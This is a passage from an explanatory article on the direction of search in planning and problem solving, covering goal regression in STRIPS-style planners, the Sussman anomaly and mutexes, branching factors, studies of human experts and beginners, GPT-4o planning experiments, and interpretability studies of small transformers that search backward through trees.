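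Suppose you are at home with some money and want to be on a train. Three actions are available:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the station | At home | At the station | At home |
| Buy a ticket | At the station, have money | Have a ticket | Have money |
| Board the train | At the station, have a ticket | On the train | At the station |

The search begins with the goal and finds the last action first:

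| Action chosen | What must hold before it |
|---|---|
| (the goal) | On the train |
| Board the train | At the station, have a ticket |
| Buy a ticket | At the station, have money |
| Walk to the station | At home, have money |

The last line describes the starting situation, so the search is over. The plan, in the order you would carry it out, is to walk to the station, buy a ticket and board the train.

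If you also want to have money once you are on the train, the goal becomes "on the train, have money". Boarding is still usable because it doesn't delete the money, and the new goal is "at the station, have a ticket, have money". Buying a ticket would add "have a ticket" but delete "have money", so the rule excludes it. Walking is usable and leads to "at home, have a ticket, have money". You don't have a ticket at home, and the only action that adds one still deletes the money, so no usable actions are left.

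The search therefore shows that no plan exists using the three actions as the table describes them. A traveller with enough money for two tickets could reach the goal, but "have money" is a single fact in the table, and buying a ticket deletes it. If the description is too coarse, a correct search can rule out a plan that would work.

Adding a fourth action can change the answer. Suppose the station has a cash machine, and using it requires being at the station, adds "have money" and deletes nothing. From "at the station, have a ticket, have money", the planner can now choose the cash machine, which leaves "at the station, have a ticket", and the rest of the search goes as before. The plan is to walk to the station, buy a ticket, withdraw cash and board. The rule correctly places the withdrawal after the purchase, because the purchase deletes the money.

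A goal like "at the station, have a ticket" doesn't specify the weather or what else you are carrying. Bonet and Geffner stress that a set of facts in a backward search stands for every situation in which those facts hold, while a forward search moves from one complete situation to another. The two searches are therefore not symmetric in planning, as they are in a sliding-tile puzzle, where the goal is one complete arrangement of the tiles.

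### Backward induction

Backward induction looks for the best plan, while the procedures described so far look for any plan that works. The solver starts with the decisions nearest the goal, works out the best choice at each, and uses the results to evaluate earlier decisions.

Suppose a driver wants the quickest route to a destination. From the start, it takes 2 minutes to reach A or 5 to reach B. Both towns have roads to C and D, and only C and D have roads to the destination. Working from the destination gives:

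| Place | Choices | Shortest remaining time |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3 to the destination | 3 |
| D | 7 to the destination | 7 |
| A | Through C: 9 + 3 = 12. Through D: 4 + 7 = 11 | 11 |
| B | Through C: 2 + 3 = 5. Through D: 4 + 7 = 11 | 5 |
| Start | Through A: 2 + 11 = 13. Through B: 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 |

The quickest route goes through B and C and takes 10 minutes. A driver who took the shortest road at each junction would go through A and D and take 13 minutes.

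There are only four routes here, so the driver could easily have added up each one. With ten stages of two towns each, there would be 1,024 routes, but the table would need only 38 additions because it reuses the best time from each town. The driver could also work forward from the start, recording the shortest time to each town, and find the same route with the same number of additions. But the backward table also gives the best next road from every town. If the driver goes to A by mistake, the table shows that D should come next.

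The method assumes that the best way to continue depends only on where the driver is. If the road from C had a toll, the best route would also depend on whether the driver still had cash. The table would need separate rows for "at C with cash" and "at C without cash". As in the train example, the description has to include everything that an earlier choice could use up.

### Subgoals that undo one another

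A goal often has several parts, and trying to achieve them one at a time can fail. The standard example involves three blocks. Block C is on top of block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A robot can move only one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it.

Notes from the University of Illinois show what happens with both orders. If the planner starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B. It then needs B on C, but it can't move B without taking A off again. If it starts with "B on C", it puts B on C while C is still on A. A is then at the bottom of the pile, and the planner has to take the whole pile apart to reach it.

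This is the Sussman anomaly, named after Sussman (1973), whose thesis describes HACKER, a program that improved with practice by building up a library of procedures. According to Tate (1975), Sussman used the term "linear assumption" for the idea that a planner can achieve one goal and then simply continue with a plan for the next. STRIPS made this assumption too. If it failed with the goals in one order, it could try them in another, but in this example both orders fail.

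STRIPS and HACKER could also undo a goal and then achieve it again. Tate (1974) notes in *Interacting Goals* that this often made STRIPS's plans longer than necessary. With the blocks, a planner that started with "A on B" would move C to the table, put A on B, take A off, put B on C and put A back on B, for a total of five moves. Starting with "B on C" and restoring undone goals in the same way takes seven.

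Three moves are enough: C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The first and last moves serve the goal "A on B", and the middle one serves "B on C". The planner can't finish either goal's steps before starting on the other's, so it has to interleave them.

Goal regression finds this plan without any special treatment, because it keeps both parts of the goal in view:

| Move chosen | What must hold before it |
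|---|---|
| (the goal) | A on B, B on C |
| A from the table onto B | B on C, A on the table, A clear, B clear |
| B from the table onto C | A on the table, A clear, B on the table, B clear, C clear |
| C from A onto the table | C on A, C clear, A on the table, B on the table, B clear |

(A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it.) The last line matches the starting situation. So the anomaly affects planners that work on one goal at a time, and working backward doesn't cause it.

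Other remedies let the planner work on one goal at a time but change the order of the steps. *Achieving Several Goals Simultaneously* (Waldinger 1981, first published in 1977) proposes making a plan for one goal and then modifying it to achieve the other too. For "A on B", the plan is to move C to the table and then A onto B. Adding "B onto C" at the end would undo the first goal, so the planner looks for an earlier place. By regression, the planner finds that A and B must both be clear just before A moves. Putting B on C at that point leaves both clear, so the new move fits between the two old ones.

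A partial-order planner chooses the steps it needs but leaves their order open until there is a reason to put one before another. Dyer's *CS 540 Lecture Notes* uses the example of setting a table. The tablecloth needs an empty table, so it has to go on first, but the glasses, plates and silverware can follow in any order. The blocks, however, have to move in a fixed order. C has to move before B because B will end up on top of C, and B has to move before A because A will end up on top of B.

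*On the complexity of blocks-world planning* shows that finding a plan for problems like the Sussman anomaly is quite easy, but finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that stays fast for every large case. The difficulty comes from what the paper calls deadlocks, in which blocks get in each other's way in a circle. The Sussman anomaly contains no deadlock, and a simple planner described in the paper finds the shortest solution.

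### Subgoals that no situation can satisfy

Working backward can also produce a goal whose facts are each possible alone but can't all be true at once. In the blocks example, the planner might have tried "B onto C" as the last move. Before that move, A would already have to be on B, but B would also have to be clear, with nothing on it.

The same thing can happen in the train example. From "at the station, have a ticket", the planner could choose walking before it chose buying a ticket. Walking leaves "at home, have a ticket". Buying a ticket then leaves "at home, at the station, have money", which requires being in two places at once. The regression rule still gives a sufficient condition, though an impossible one, just as a false statement can be a sufficient condition for a theorem.

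With three actions, the search soon runs out of options and backtracks. In a larger problem, it might spend a long time searching for ways to reach an impossible situation. Bonet and Geffner report that such impossible goals are common in regression planning and cause a lot of useless search. Their example is a goal in which two blocks sit directly on a third, although there is room for only one.

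Their remedy is to find, before the search begins, pairs of facts that can never both be true, and to discard any goal that contains such a pair. They call these pairs mutexes, short for "mutually exclusive". A simple test shows that "at home" and "at the station" are a mutex, because you start in only one of these places, and the action that takes you to the other deletes the fact that you are at the first.

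That test misses the two blocks, because putting block a on block d doesn't delete the fact that block c is on d. But putting a on d has a precondition that d is clear, and d can't be clear while c is on it. Bonet and Geffner therefore accept a pair of facts as a mutex if the two aren't both true at the start and every action that adds one either deletes the other, or doesn't add the other and has a precondition that can't be true at the same time as the other.

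The test works even though one mutex can depend on another, because none of the pairs is true at the start. Some action would have to be the first to make a pair true, and the test rules out every such action.

Checking facts in pairs can miss conflicts among three or more. For example, any two of three friends can share a bench for two, but all three can't. The planner may therefore keep an impossible goal, but it never discards a possible one. Planners accept this because working out exactly which situations are reachable from the start would take too long, as Linköping University's *Planning Graphs and PG Heuristics* (2018) explains.

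### Endless loops

A backward search can also return to a goal it is already working on. Suppose a program has the rule "if Ben is Ann's sibling, then Ann is Ben's sibling", and another rule with the names swapped. To show that Ann is Ben's sibling, it tries to show that Ben is Ann's sibling, which leads it back to trying to show that Ann is Ben's. The simple algorithm for backward chaining would repeat these steps forever.

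The usual remedy is to keep a list of the goals in progress and abandon any branch that repeats one. GPS gets a similar result by rejecting subgoals that are no easier than the goal they serve. Nilsson and Fikes's robot example also contains a loop. To push box C, the robot must be in the same place as the box, so either the robot goes to the box or the box is brought to the robot. But the robot would have to push the box to bring it closer, and Nilsson and Fikes assume that the program detects this circularity and drops the second option.

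In goal regression, the planner can go further and drop a new goal if it contains everything in an earlier goal on the same branch. Suppose you could also walk home from the station. From "at the station, have a ticket", the planner could choose the walk to the station and get "at home, have a ticket". It could then choose the walk home and get "at the station, have a ticket" again. Any plan that achieves the later goal already achieves the earlier one, so the two walks are unnecessary. The same is true if the later goal has extra facts, since those only make it harder to achieve.

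If a problem involves a fixed, finite set of facts, there are only finitely many goals, so a search that never repeats one must eventually stop. If the rules can keep introducing new things, the search may never stop. Suppose a program searches for a proof that Ann is human, using the rule that someone is human if their mother is. Its next goal is to show that Ann's mother is human, then that her grandmother is, and so on, without ever repeating a goal. A limit on the number of steps will stop the search, but a failure could then mean either that there was no answer or that the limit was too low.

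## Choosing which end to start from

A search needs a step limit because the number of possibilities usually grows very quickly as the search goes deeper. This number often grows faster from one end of a problem than from the other, which is the main reason to care where you start.

### Counting the options

The branching factor of a search is the number of options open at each step. Suppose it is ten and the goal is six steps away. There are 10 states one step from the start, 100 two steps away and a million six steps away, so a search that tries everything may visit about a million states. (This assumes that no two routes lead to the same state.)

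The branching factor can be very different in the other direction. Suppose you want to know whether a woman descends from a particular man six generations before her, in a family where everyone had ten children. If you start from the man, you may have to check a million people in the woman's generation. If you start from the woman, she has two parents, four grandparents and so on, so you have to check at most 64 people in the man's generation.

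Searching from both ends at once helps even when neither end is easier. If a solution takes six steps and there are ten options per step in each direction, each search goes only three steps before they meet. Together they visit about two thousand states, compared with about a million for a search from one end.

| Search | States in the last layer | States in all layers |
|---|---|---|
| One way, ten options per step, six steps | 1,000,000 | 1,111,110 |
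| Two ways, ten options per step, three steps each | 2,000 | 2,220 |
| One way, two options per step, six steps | 64 | 126 |

When you search from both ends, the side with fewer options at each step should cover more of the distance, so the best meeting point isn't always halfway. In the family tree, going three generations down from the man and three up from the woman means looking at 1,124 people, far more than the 126 you would look at by tracing her ancestors alone. Going one generation down and five up means looking at only 72.

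A problem with a fixed, finite set of states can't have ten options forward and two backward everywhere. Every move that leaves one state arrives at another, so the average number of moves into a state equals the average number out. The family tree can have this imbalance because each generation is five times as large as the one before. In most problems, then, the work saved by choosing the better end depends on how many options there are near the particular start and goal.

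In proofs, a search from the given facts can grow even faster, because a deduction can combine any two earlier results. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, give a deliberately silly example. They start with k statements, join every pair with "and", then do the same with the results. Ignoring small factors, the number of statements goes from k to k², k⁴ and k⁸, so ten statements become about a hundred million after three rounds. Hardly any of them would help prove anything interesting.

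Starting from the theorem avoids deriving all of these, but the search can still be large. To prove A, it is enough to prove B and "if B then A", and B could be any statement. Starting from the theorem narrows the search only if the solver uses a limited set of rules and lemmas, or has a good idea of which B to try.

### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a place the solver has to pass through, with few routes in or out. Ren, Ichter and Majumdar (2024), in *Thinking Forward and Backward*, give the example of a robot that has to reach a bedroom at the end of a long, narrow hallway. The hallway is the only way out of the bedroom, while many routes leave the robot's starting point and most of them lead somewhere else.

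Suppose the route has six steps, the last three are in the hallway, and every place outside the hallway offers ten options. The backward search takes three steps without any choice and then chooses among ten options at each of the next three, so it visits 3 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,113 places. The forward search may visit about a million, because the robot can't tell which of the places it can reach in three steps is the entrance to the hallway. If the hallway were at the start of the route instead, forward search would visit fewer places.

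A bottleneck in the middle helps if the solver knows about it. If every route across town uses the same bridge, you can look for a route to the bridge and then a route from the bridge to your destination. With ten options per step and the bridge halfway along a six-step route, the two searches cover 2,220 places in total, as few as the two-way search, and both run forward. A well-chosen lemma splits a proof in the same way, although the mathematician usually has to guess which lemma to use.

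### What meeting in the middle requires

In a two-way search, the solver has to notice when the two searches meet. It usually does this by storing every state found from one end and checking each new state from the other end against them. This requires enough memory to hold one side of the search. It also requires a fast way to look up states, because with a thousand states on each side, comparing every pair would take up to a million comparisons and lose most of the saving from searching both ways.

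In a sliding-tile puzzle, a program can easily look up whether a state reached from the start has also been reached from the goal. This is harder in goal regression, because the backward search produces only partial descriptions of states. The planner has to test whether a complete state reached from the start contains all the facts in one of these descriptions, rather than look for an exact match.

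The solver also has to be able to work out which states could have led to a given one. A weather simulation, for example, computes tomorrow's weather from today's, but it doesn't list the conditions that could have led to a particular storm. The number of goal states must also be manageable. In chess, an enormous number of positions are checkmate, and most are irrelevant to the current game, so starting from checkmate is practical mainly when few pieces remain.

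If the steps have different weights, the first place where the forward and backward searches meet may not lie on the route with the lowest total weight. The solver has to keep going until no unexplored route could have a lower total than the best one found.

### Experts and beginners

Some studies of people seem to count against working backward. In a 1980 paper in *Science*, Larkin, McDermott, Simon and Simon reported that beginners in physics worked backward while experts worked forward. Hambrick's (1998) summary of the paper explains the difference using a problem about a block sliding down a ramp. The solver knows the ramp's length, its angle and the coefficient of friction, and has to find the block's speed at the bottom.

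The beginner starts with the speed and finds an equation that links it to the length of the ramp and the block's acceleration. The acceleration is unknown, so the beginner looks for an equation for it, which leads to the forces on the block and so to the angle and friction. This is backward chaining with equations as the rules. The expert first calculates the acceleration from the angle and friction, then uses it to find the speed.

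The evidence for this contrast began with a 1978 study in which Simon and Simon compared only one expert with one novice on a series of problems about motion in a straight line. The expert was about four times as fast. *Models of competence in solving physics problems* (Larkin, McDermott and colleagues, 1980) then presented two computer programs, one modelling more competent solvers and the other less competent ones. The order in which the programs applied physical principles matched people's order well. That supports the description of the two strategies, but it doesn't show that a beginner would do better by copying the expert.

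A later program of Larkin's, called Able, suggests why copying experts might not work for beginners. Able starts out working backward. Whenever it calculates an unknown quantity from an equation, it stores a new rule for calculating that quantity when the others in the equation are known. As the rules accumulate, the program increasingly goes straight from the given quantities to the answer. It learns each rule from a single success, which is unrealistically fast for a person. But if people learn in roughly this way, experts can work forward because they have already worked backward through many similar problems, and beginners don't yet have the rules that make working forward efficient.

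Experts also go back to means-ends analysis when physics problems get harder, which suggests that the direction they choose depends on how familiar the problem is to them. The ramp is a routine exercise for a physicist but a real problem for a student, so comparing them on it doesn't separate the effect of strategy from the effect of knowledge. The results also depend on who counts as a beginner. Some comparisons of experts with students who had taken about one college course found no difference in general strategy, and the different strategy appeared mainly in people with only a few hours of training.

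#### Diagnosis

A doctor can reason forward from a patient's symptoms and test results to a disease, or backward from a possible disease by checking whether it would explain them. The doctor doesn't know the answer in advance, so backward reasoning starts from a guess. MYCIN similarly took possible diseases as its goals, one after another.

Patel and Groen (1986) asked seven cardiologists to read about a case of acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining, then diagnose it and explain the underlying disease process. They found that forward reasoning alone could account for the explanations of those who got the diagnosis right. Those who got it wrong tended to mix forward and backward reasoning.

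All seven doctors were specialists, so a general lack of expertise can't easily explain the difference. But the study doesn't show that backward reasoning caused the errors. Doctors have little choice but to test guesses when they don't recognise a disease, and no need to when they do. Related research found that expert physicians reasoned backward about the unfamiliar or uncertain parts of a case, sometimes switching direction several times. Patel and Groen also analysed the doctors' explanations, and a doctor who has just recognised a disease may explain it in forward order without having found it that way.

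A better test is to tell people which direction to use. Norman, Brooks and colleagues did this with psychology undergraduates learning to read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They asked one group to list a recording's features before making a diagnosis. The other group tried to work out the diagnosis first and then looked for supporting features.

| Experiment | Features first (forward) | Diagnosis first (backward) |
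|---|---|---|
| Forward group loses the recording after listing features | 41.9% correct | 61.3% correct |
| Forward group keeps the recording | 49.4% correct | 61.9% correct |

The first experiment put the forward group at a disadvantage because they had to make the diagnosis from their own list. The gap was smaller in the second experiment but still statistically significant. Beginners may not know which features matter until they have a disease in mind. The backward group may also have done better because they looked at the recording as a whole, which Norman and colleagues treat as part of the same approach. Either way, the result makes it hard to argue that beginners get worse answers because they work backward.

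### Solving a problem and learning from it

Another possible disadvantage of working backward is that people can solve a problem this way without learning much from it. Sweller (2016), in *Story of a Research Program*, traces this idea to a number puzzle that he and two students gave to undergraduates. The undergraduates had to turn one number into another using only two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 29. The researchers chose the numbers so that the solution was always to alternate the two moves, starting with multiplication.

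For example, this puzzle is easier to solve from the end. The shortest way from 15 to 19 goes through 45, 16 and 48. Since 19 isn't a multiple of three, the last move must have been a subtraction from 48. The number before 48 could have been 16 or 77, and neither is a multiple of three, so the move before that must also have been a subtraction. A complete backward search reaches 15 after looking at no more than 8 numbers, while a complete forward search of four moves covers about 30.

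Sweller's undergraduates solved the puzzles with few failures, but very few of them discovered the rule, which was that alternating the moves would solve a puzzle of any length. Sweller concluded that they were using means-ends analysis, which requires keeping the present number, the goal, the difference between them and the possible moves in mind at once. That left too little working memory, the small store of information people can hold while thinking, to notice the pattern.

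Sweller's *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988) argues, with a computational model, that means-ends analysis takes up mental capacity that a learner needs for recognising types of problem. If so, people should learn more when they have no specific goal. For example, a student asked to find as many angles as possible in a diagram can't work backward from a particular angle. Sweller and Levine had tried removing the specific goal from puzzles in 1982, and people became much better at transferring what they had learned to new problems. Sweller and his colleagues then found a similar benefit in geometry and physics.

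Replacing the goal works in a geometry exercise because there are only a few angles to find. Someone who tried to prove everything that follows from the axioms of arithmetic would face the growth that Barkeshli and colleagues describe, and would be unlikely to find the theorem they needed.

Sweller's group also found that students learned algebra better by studying worked solutions than by solving the same problems. They found no such benefit from conventional worked examples in geometry and physics, where students had to keep looking back and forth between a diagram and a separate text, which also used up working memory. The benefit appeared once the researchers put the text on the diagram. So working backward seems to hinder learning in the same way as anything else that fills working memory.

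These results are consistent with the search figures. The number puzzle takes fewer steps when worked backward from the end, and the undergraduates did solve it. A teacher who wants students to remember a method has a good reason not to give them a specific goal, but leaving out the goal doesn't help someone who just needs the answer.

### A language model planning from both ends

A language model writes its plan one token at a time, so planning in one direction might be harder for it than planning in the other, for reasons unrelated to the size of the search. Ren, Ichter and Majumdar tested this in 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

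In most of the problems, the model had to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 10 or 12 numbered points joined at random. The shortest path always had four steps. Links worked in both directions in some networks and in only one direction in others, which are called directed graphs. In the remaining problems, the model had to turn one list of numbers into another with operations such as reversing the list, or rearrange coloured blocks.

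They compared several ways of planning. In the first, GPT-4o wrote the plan from start to goal. In the second, it wrote the plan from goal to start, and they then reversed the order. In the third, they swapped the start and the goal, had the model plan forward through the reversed problem, and then reversed the resulting plan. In the fourth, they chose at random between the original and swapped problems on each attempt. The model had up to six attempts per problem, checked its own plans and submitted one.

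| Problems | Forward | Backward | Start and goal exchanged | Original and exchanged mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed graphs, 12 points | 62.5% | 29.0% | 67.0% | 80.0% |
| Two-way graphs, 12 points | 82.5% | 74.5% | 84.5% | 93.5% |
| Number lists (shift, reverse, swap) | 50.0% | 36.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| Blocks | 39.5% | 20.5% | 34.5% | 48.5% |

Each figure is an average over 200 problems, with a standard error of about two to three and a half percentage points, so the small differences between the forward and exchanged versions may be due to chance. The shortfall for backward plans on directed graphs is far too large to be due to chance. On graphs, GPT-4o generally did better in the direction in which a standard search program needed fewer steps. But at similar levels of difficulty, it did worse when it had to write the plan backward.

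Ren and colleagues suggest that this bias may come from writing left to right, and from training data that mostly present plans in forward order. The format of the directed graphs probably made it worse. For each point, the prompt listed the points it led to, as in "Node 0 points to nodes 7, 9". The model could step forward by reading a single line, but to step backward it had to search the whole list for lines that mentioned the point. In the exchanged version, GPT-4o first rewrote the list with every link reversed, which gave it a more convenient list and an extra written step. In the two-way graphs, each line already listed all of a point's neighbours, and the backward deficit was much smaller. Exchanging the ends removed the deficit there too, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

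Starting from the easier end also explains only part of the 80 percent. Mixing ordinary forward plans with ordinary backward ones reached 76.0 percent on the same directed graphs, even though the backward plans were poor on their own. Different directions produce different mistakes, so the model has more varied plans to choose from. In one blocks problem, GPT-4o repeatedly tried to move a block before unstacking it when it planned from the start, but an attempt on the exchanged problem avoided the error.

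#### When exchanging the ends doesn't help

With blocks, planning only on the problem with start and goal swapped did slightly worse than planning forward. The original start describes every block, but the goal may specify only that the red block is on the orange one. After the swap, the model has to invent the rest of the starting arrangement and reach a fully specified goal. The method also requires every action to have a reverse. This is easy for blocks, since the reverse of putting yellow on red is unstacking yellow from red. For directed graphs, the model has to reverse the links first, and it sometimes made mistakes.

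Planning direction made little difference for some of the number lists. If the operations can double or halve a list, the lengths of the starting and goal lists show that one of those operations is needed, whichever end the model starts from. On one such set, forward planning solved 53.5 percent of the problems and backward planning solved 52.0 percent.

Ren and colleagues also let GPT-4o choose which end to start from. It picked the direction with the smaller search 78.5 percent of the time on two-way graphs and 60.5 percent of the time on directed ones. On two-way graphs, a single attempt in the chosen direction succeeded more often than always planning forward or always swapping the start and goal. On directed graphs, choosing a direction worked no better than planning forward, because the errors in reversing the links remained.

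#### What has changed since GPT-4o

The prompt for the graph problems told GPT-4o to write only the path, so the model couldn't write out a search before committing to the first step. As of late 2026, leading models usually reason at length before answering. They can search for a path in any order, rewrite an inconvenient list, and then give the answer in whatever order the user wants. The 29 percent result came from one older model under a restrictive prompt and is a poor guide to what current models can do.

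The trend across models in the 2024 study suggests the same. Ren and colleagues also tested two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and found that the more capable models made fewer errors in checking plans. GPT-3.5 Turbo approved every blocks plan it wrote and solved almost none of the problems. Theorem provers from 2025 and 2026, such as Hilbert and Goedel-Architect, depend on language models to propose subgoals for a theorem, which is much harder backward work than reversing a four-step path. But Lean checks their steps, and nobody compared them with a version that had to start from the axioms, so their success doesn't show whether the bias towards forward planning has disappeared.

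### Signs that favour each direction

Starting from the goal tends to work better when:

- the goal is specific, and only a few actions or rules could produce it
- there is a bottleneck close to the goal
- the given facts allow a great many moves or deductions, and most of them are irrelevant
- the problem is unfamiliar, and the given facts don't suggest a first step

Starting from the given facts tends to work better when:

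- many different outcomes would count as success
- there are few options at the start, or a bottleneck close to it
- it is hard to work out what could have led to a given state
- you recognise the type of problem and know what to calculate first
- you want to learn a method, and there are only a few things to find

If the number of options is similar at both ends and you can tell when the two searches have reached the same state, searching from both ends usually takes less work than searching from only one.

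## Backward search inside small trained networks

Ren and colleagues could compare only the plans that GPT-4o wrote, and the order of the steps in a written plan is weak evidence of how the model found it. To learn whether a network searched from the start or from the goal, researchers have to examine its activations, which is easiest in a small network trained on a single task.

The researchers generate the problems themselves, so they know the right answers and the methods that would find them. They can predict what each part of the network should compute if the network uses a particular method, then change that part and see whether the output changes as predicted. Such predictions are much harder to make about a large language model writing a paragraph, because there is no short list of methods it might be using.

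### A network that climbs a tree

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to find paths in trees. Each tree has 16 numbered nodes. Every node except the root has one parent, and no node has more than two children. The prompt lists the 15 links between parents and children in random order, then gives the goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf, a node without children. The network has to write the path from the root down to the goal.

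The root may have two children, and its own links don't show which one leads to the goal. Working backward from the goal requires no choices, because each node has only one parent. But the network can't write out a search before answering, because the first node it writes must be the right child.

The network has six layers and 1.2 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each layer has one attention head, a component that copies information from one token position to another. After training on 150,000 trees, the network wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 percent of 15,000 new trees. It can't have succeeded by memorising trees, since there are about 21 trillion ways to assign 16 numbers to 16 places.

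Suppose the path is 7, 2, 11, 5, 14, and the root, 7, has another child, 9. The prompt ends with the root, so that is the network's current position when it has to choose between 2 and 9. According to Brinkmann and colleagues' analysis, the heads copy these nodes to that position:

| Layer | Node copied to the current position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14, the goal |
| 2 | 5, the parent of 14 |
| 3 | 11, the parent of 5 |
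| 4 | 2, the parent of 11 |
| 5 | 7, the root |
| 6 | None, because the climb is over |

The head in the first layer also prepares the list of links by copying the number of each link's parent to the child's position, so that both numbers are in one place. Each later head can then do a step of backward chaining, with the links as rules, by finding the link whose child is the node the search has just reached and copying that link's parent.

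The network then writes 2, the node just below the root, and runs again to choose the next node. The finished answer is 2, 11, 5, 14, which looks exactly like the result of a forward search.

### Swapping activations between trees

Brinkmann and colleagues first checked this account with probes, simple classifiers trained to read particular information from activations. After the first layer, a probe reading the child's position could identify both ends of a link, and another reading the current position could identify the goal. Before that layer, both probes did very poorly. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

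Brinkmann and colleagues therefore ran a causal test. If the third layer's head only supplies the node two links above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there. In the example, that node is 11, so they recorded the head's output on another tree with 11 two links above its goal and inserted it into the network while it was working on the first tree. If the head had also been carrying other information the network needed, the swap should have made the predictions worse.

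They did this for each layer with the node that the hypothesis assigned to it, and measured the result with a formula based on loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are:

**performance recovered = (loss after swap − loss from guessing) / (loss of intact network − loss from guessing)**

A result of 100 percent means the swap did no harm, and zero means it left the network no better than guessing, which here means giving every token the same probability.

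For paths of up to five links, the network recovered close to 100 percent. This limit is expected, because the first of the six layers fetches the goal and each of the other five can climb one link. The result is strong evidence for backward chaining, much stronger than the probes alone could provide. However, Brinkmann and colleagues trained the network on shuffled lists but analysed only prompts that listed the links from the leaves up to the root. They report only preliminary signs that it does much the same with other orders.

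### When the path is too long

When a path in these trees has more than five links, the first four layers still mostly climb from the goal, but the last two behave differently. If the researchers swap activations as though all six layers were still climbing, the network gives wrong answers with high confidence.

Part of the explanation is that the network also climbs from other nodes in the tree. It stores these pieces of path at positions it doesn't otherwise use, such as those of commas. These positions come before the goal in the prompt, and information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so the network can't use the goal to choose which pieces to prepare. If the climb from the goal reaches node B, and a stored piece leads from B up to A, the network can join the two and skip several single steps.

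Replacing the activations at these storage positions had no effect when the goal was up to four links away, very little effect at five, and a significant effect beyond that. So the network uses the stored pieces mainly when the simple climb is not enough.

The network also raises the probability of the current node's children if they have children of their own, a shortcut that doesn't involve searching for the goal. This is often a good guess on a long path. A path of ten links uses 11 of the 16 nodes, which leaves five for the side branches, so a wrong turn is likely to lead straight to a leaf.

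The 99.7 percent accuracy therefore comes from a mixture of backward search, stored pieces and guesses, and nobody could have distinguished these by looking only at the answers.

### Writing the search out

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer can learn the task without the extra layers if it writes down its intermediate steps. One layer and two attention heads are enough if the transformer first writes the path from the goal to the root and then reverses it.

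With the same tree, their network writes eight pairs of nodes:

| Stage | What the network writes |
|---|---|
| Backward | 14–5, 5–11, 11–2, 2–7 |
| Forward | 7–2, 2–11, 11–5, 5–14 |

One head finds the next pair. The other marks each pair with the current stage, changing the marker once the network reaches the root. In the backward stage, the first head looks up each node's parent in the prompt. In the forward stage, the markers direct it to the pairs the network has already written. The prompt lists two children for node 7, but the written path contains only one of them, so there is only one possible next step.

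The proof also shows that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters to reduce errors, leads to this solution when all the trainable parameters start at zero. The trained network also works on trees of other shapes. The proof assumes a simplified transformer and training trees in which every node above the bottom level has exactly two children. In a small experiment, the error also fell towards zero on 1,024 test trees whose nodes had up to three children.

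Both networks search backward, but they differ in almost everything else:

| | Brinkmann and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 6 | 1 |
| Location of the backward path | Activations | Written output |
| Limit on the backward climb | 5 links | Number of steps written |
| Training examples | Forward paths only | Backward path, then forward path |

The last row affects how to interpret each result. Yang and colleagues' network learned to work backward because every training example did so, while Brinkmann and colleagues' network learned to search backward from forward answers alone.

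In Yang and colleagues' network, the answer also depends on the written path, because the forward stage reads from it. A wrong pair in the backward stage would therefore lead to a wrong answer. This makes the trace a reliable record of the search, but only because of how this network works. Writing intermediate steps doesn't by itself ensure that the answer depends on them.

### Networks that don't find the backward route

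Training on forward paths doesn't always produce a hidden backward search. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, used a star-shaped graph in which several arms of equal length lead away from the start and one ends at the goal. Tracing that arm back from the goal involves no choices. Yet networks trained to write the path from start to goal picked an arm at random, so with five arms they were right about a fifth of the time.

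The cause is the training method. As a network learns to predict each node in the path, it is given the correct earlier nodes. Once it has the first node of the correct arm, it can predict the rest by following the only link onward, without using the goal. Only the first node requires a search, and the network gets no help learning the steps of that search. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks to write the same path from goal to start, even small ones learned the task.

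A likely reason Brinkmann and colleagues' network succeeded is that their trees contain choices at many distances from the goal. A network can learn to climb one link for the last choice on a path, then two links for the one before, and so on. The star has only one choice, which is always the full length of an arm from the goal.

Other networks learn to search without starting specifically from the goal. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on graphs in which a node can have several parents. At each node's position, the network built a set of the other nodes reachable from it. If one set shows that 3 can be reached from 1, and another that 5 can be reached from 3, the next layer can combine them to show that 5 can be reached from 1. The sets can double in size at each layer, so this method can cover much longer distances than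 climbing one link at a time.

The networks learned to search only when their training examples were carefully balanced. Most random graphs can be solved by looking one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on those did badly when the goal was further away. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern in transformers trained to tell whether two nodes are connected. Networks trained on graphs small enough for their depth learned the exact method, while those trained on larger graphs learned a shortcut based on how many links each node had.

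Trees are also unusually easy to search. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) point out in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that general directed graphs contain loops and dead ends, so a search must track visited nodes and sometimes turn back. They proved that two layers are enough to do this efficiently, while a single layer would have to be far wider on graphs with many links. They also proved that a two-layer network can learn the method from suitable examples, but this network searches forward from the start, writing down each node it visits.

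With more layers, such a network could look further ahead before each step. Ma and Sojoudi describe a design in which a network with *k* layers, for *k* ≥ 3, looks 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps ahead, or two steps with three layers and nine with six. The design shows what the layers could compute, but the proof about learning covers only the two-layer network.

### Planning in Sokoban

In all of these path-finding tasks, the researchers gave the network the correct path to imitate. The puzzle game Sokoban is a better test of whether networks learn to plan without being shown how. The player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each box is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

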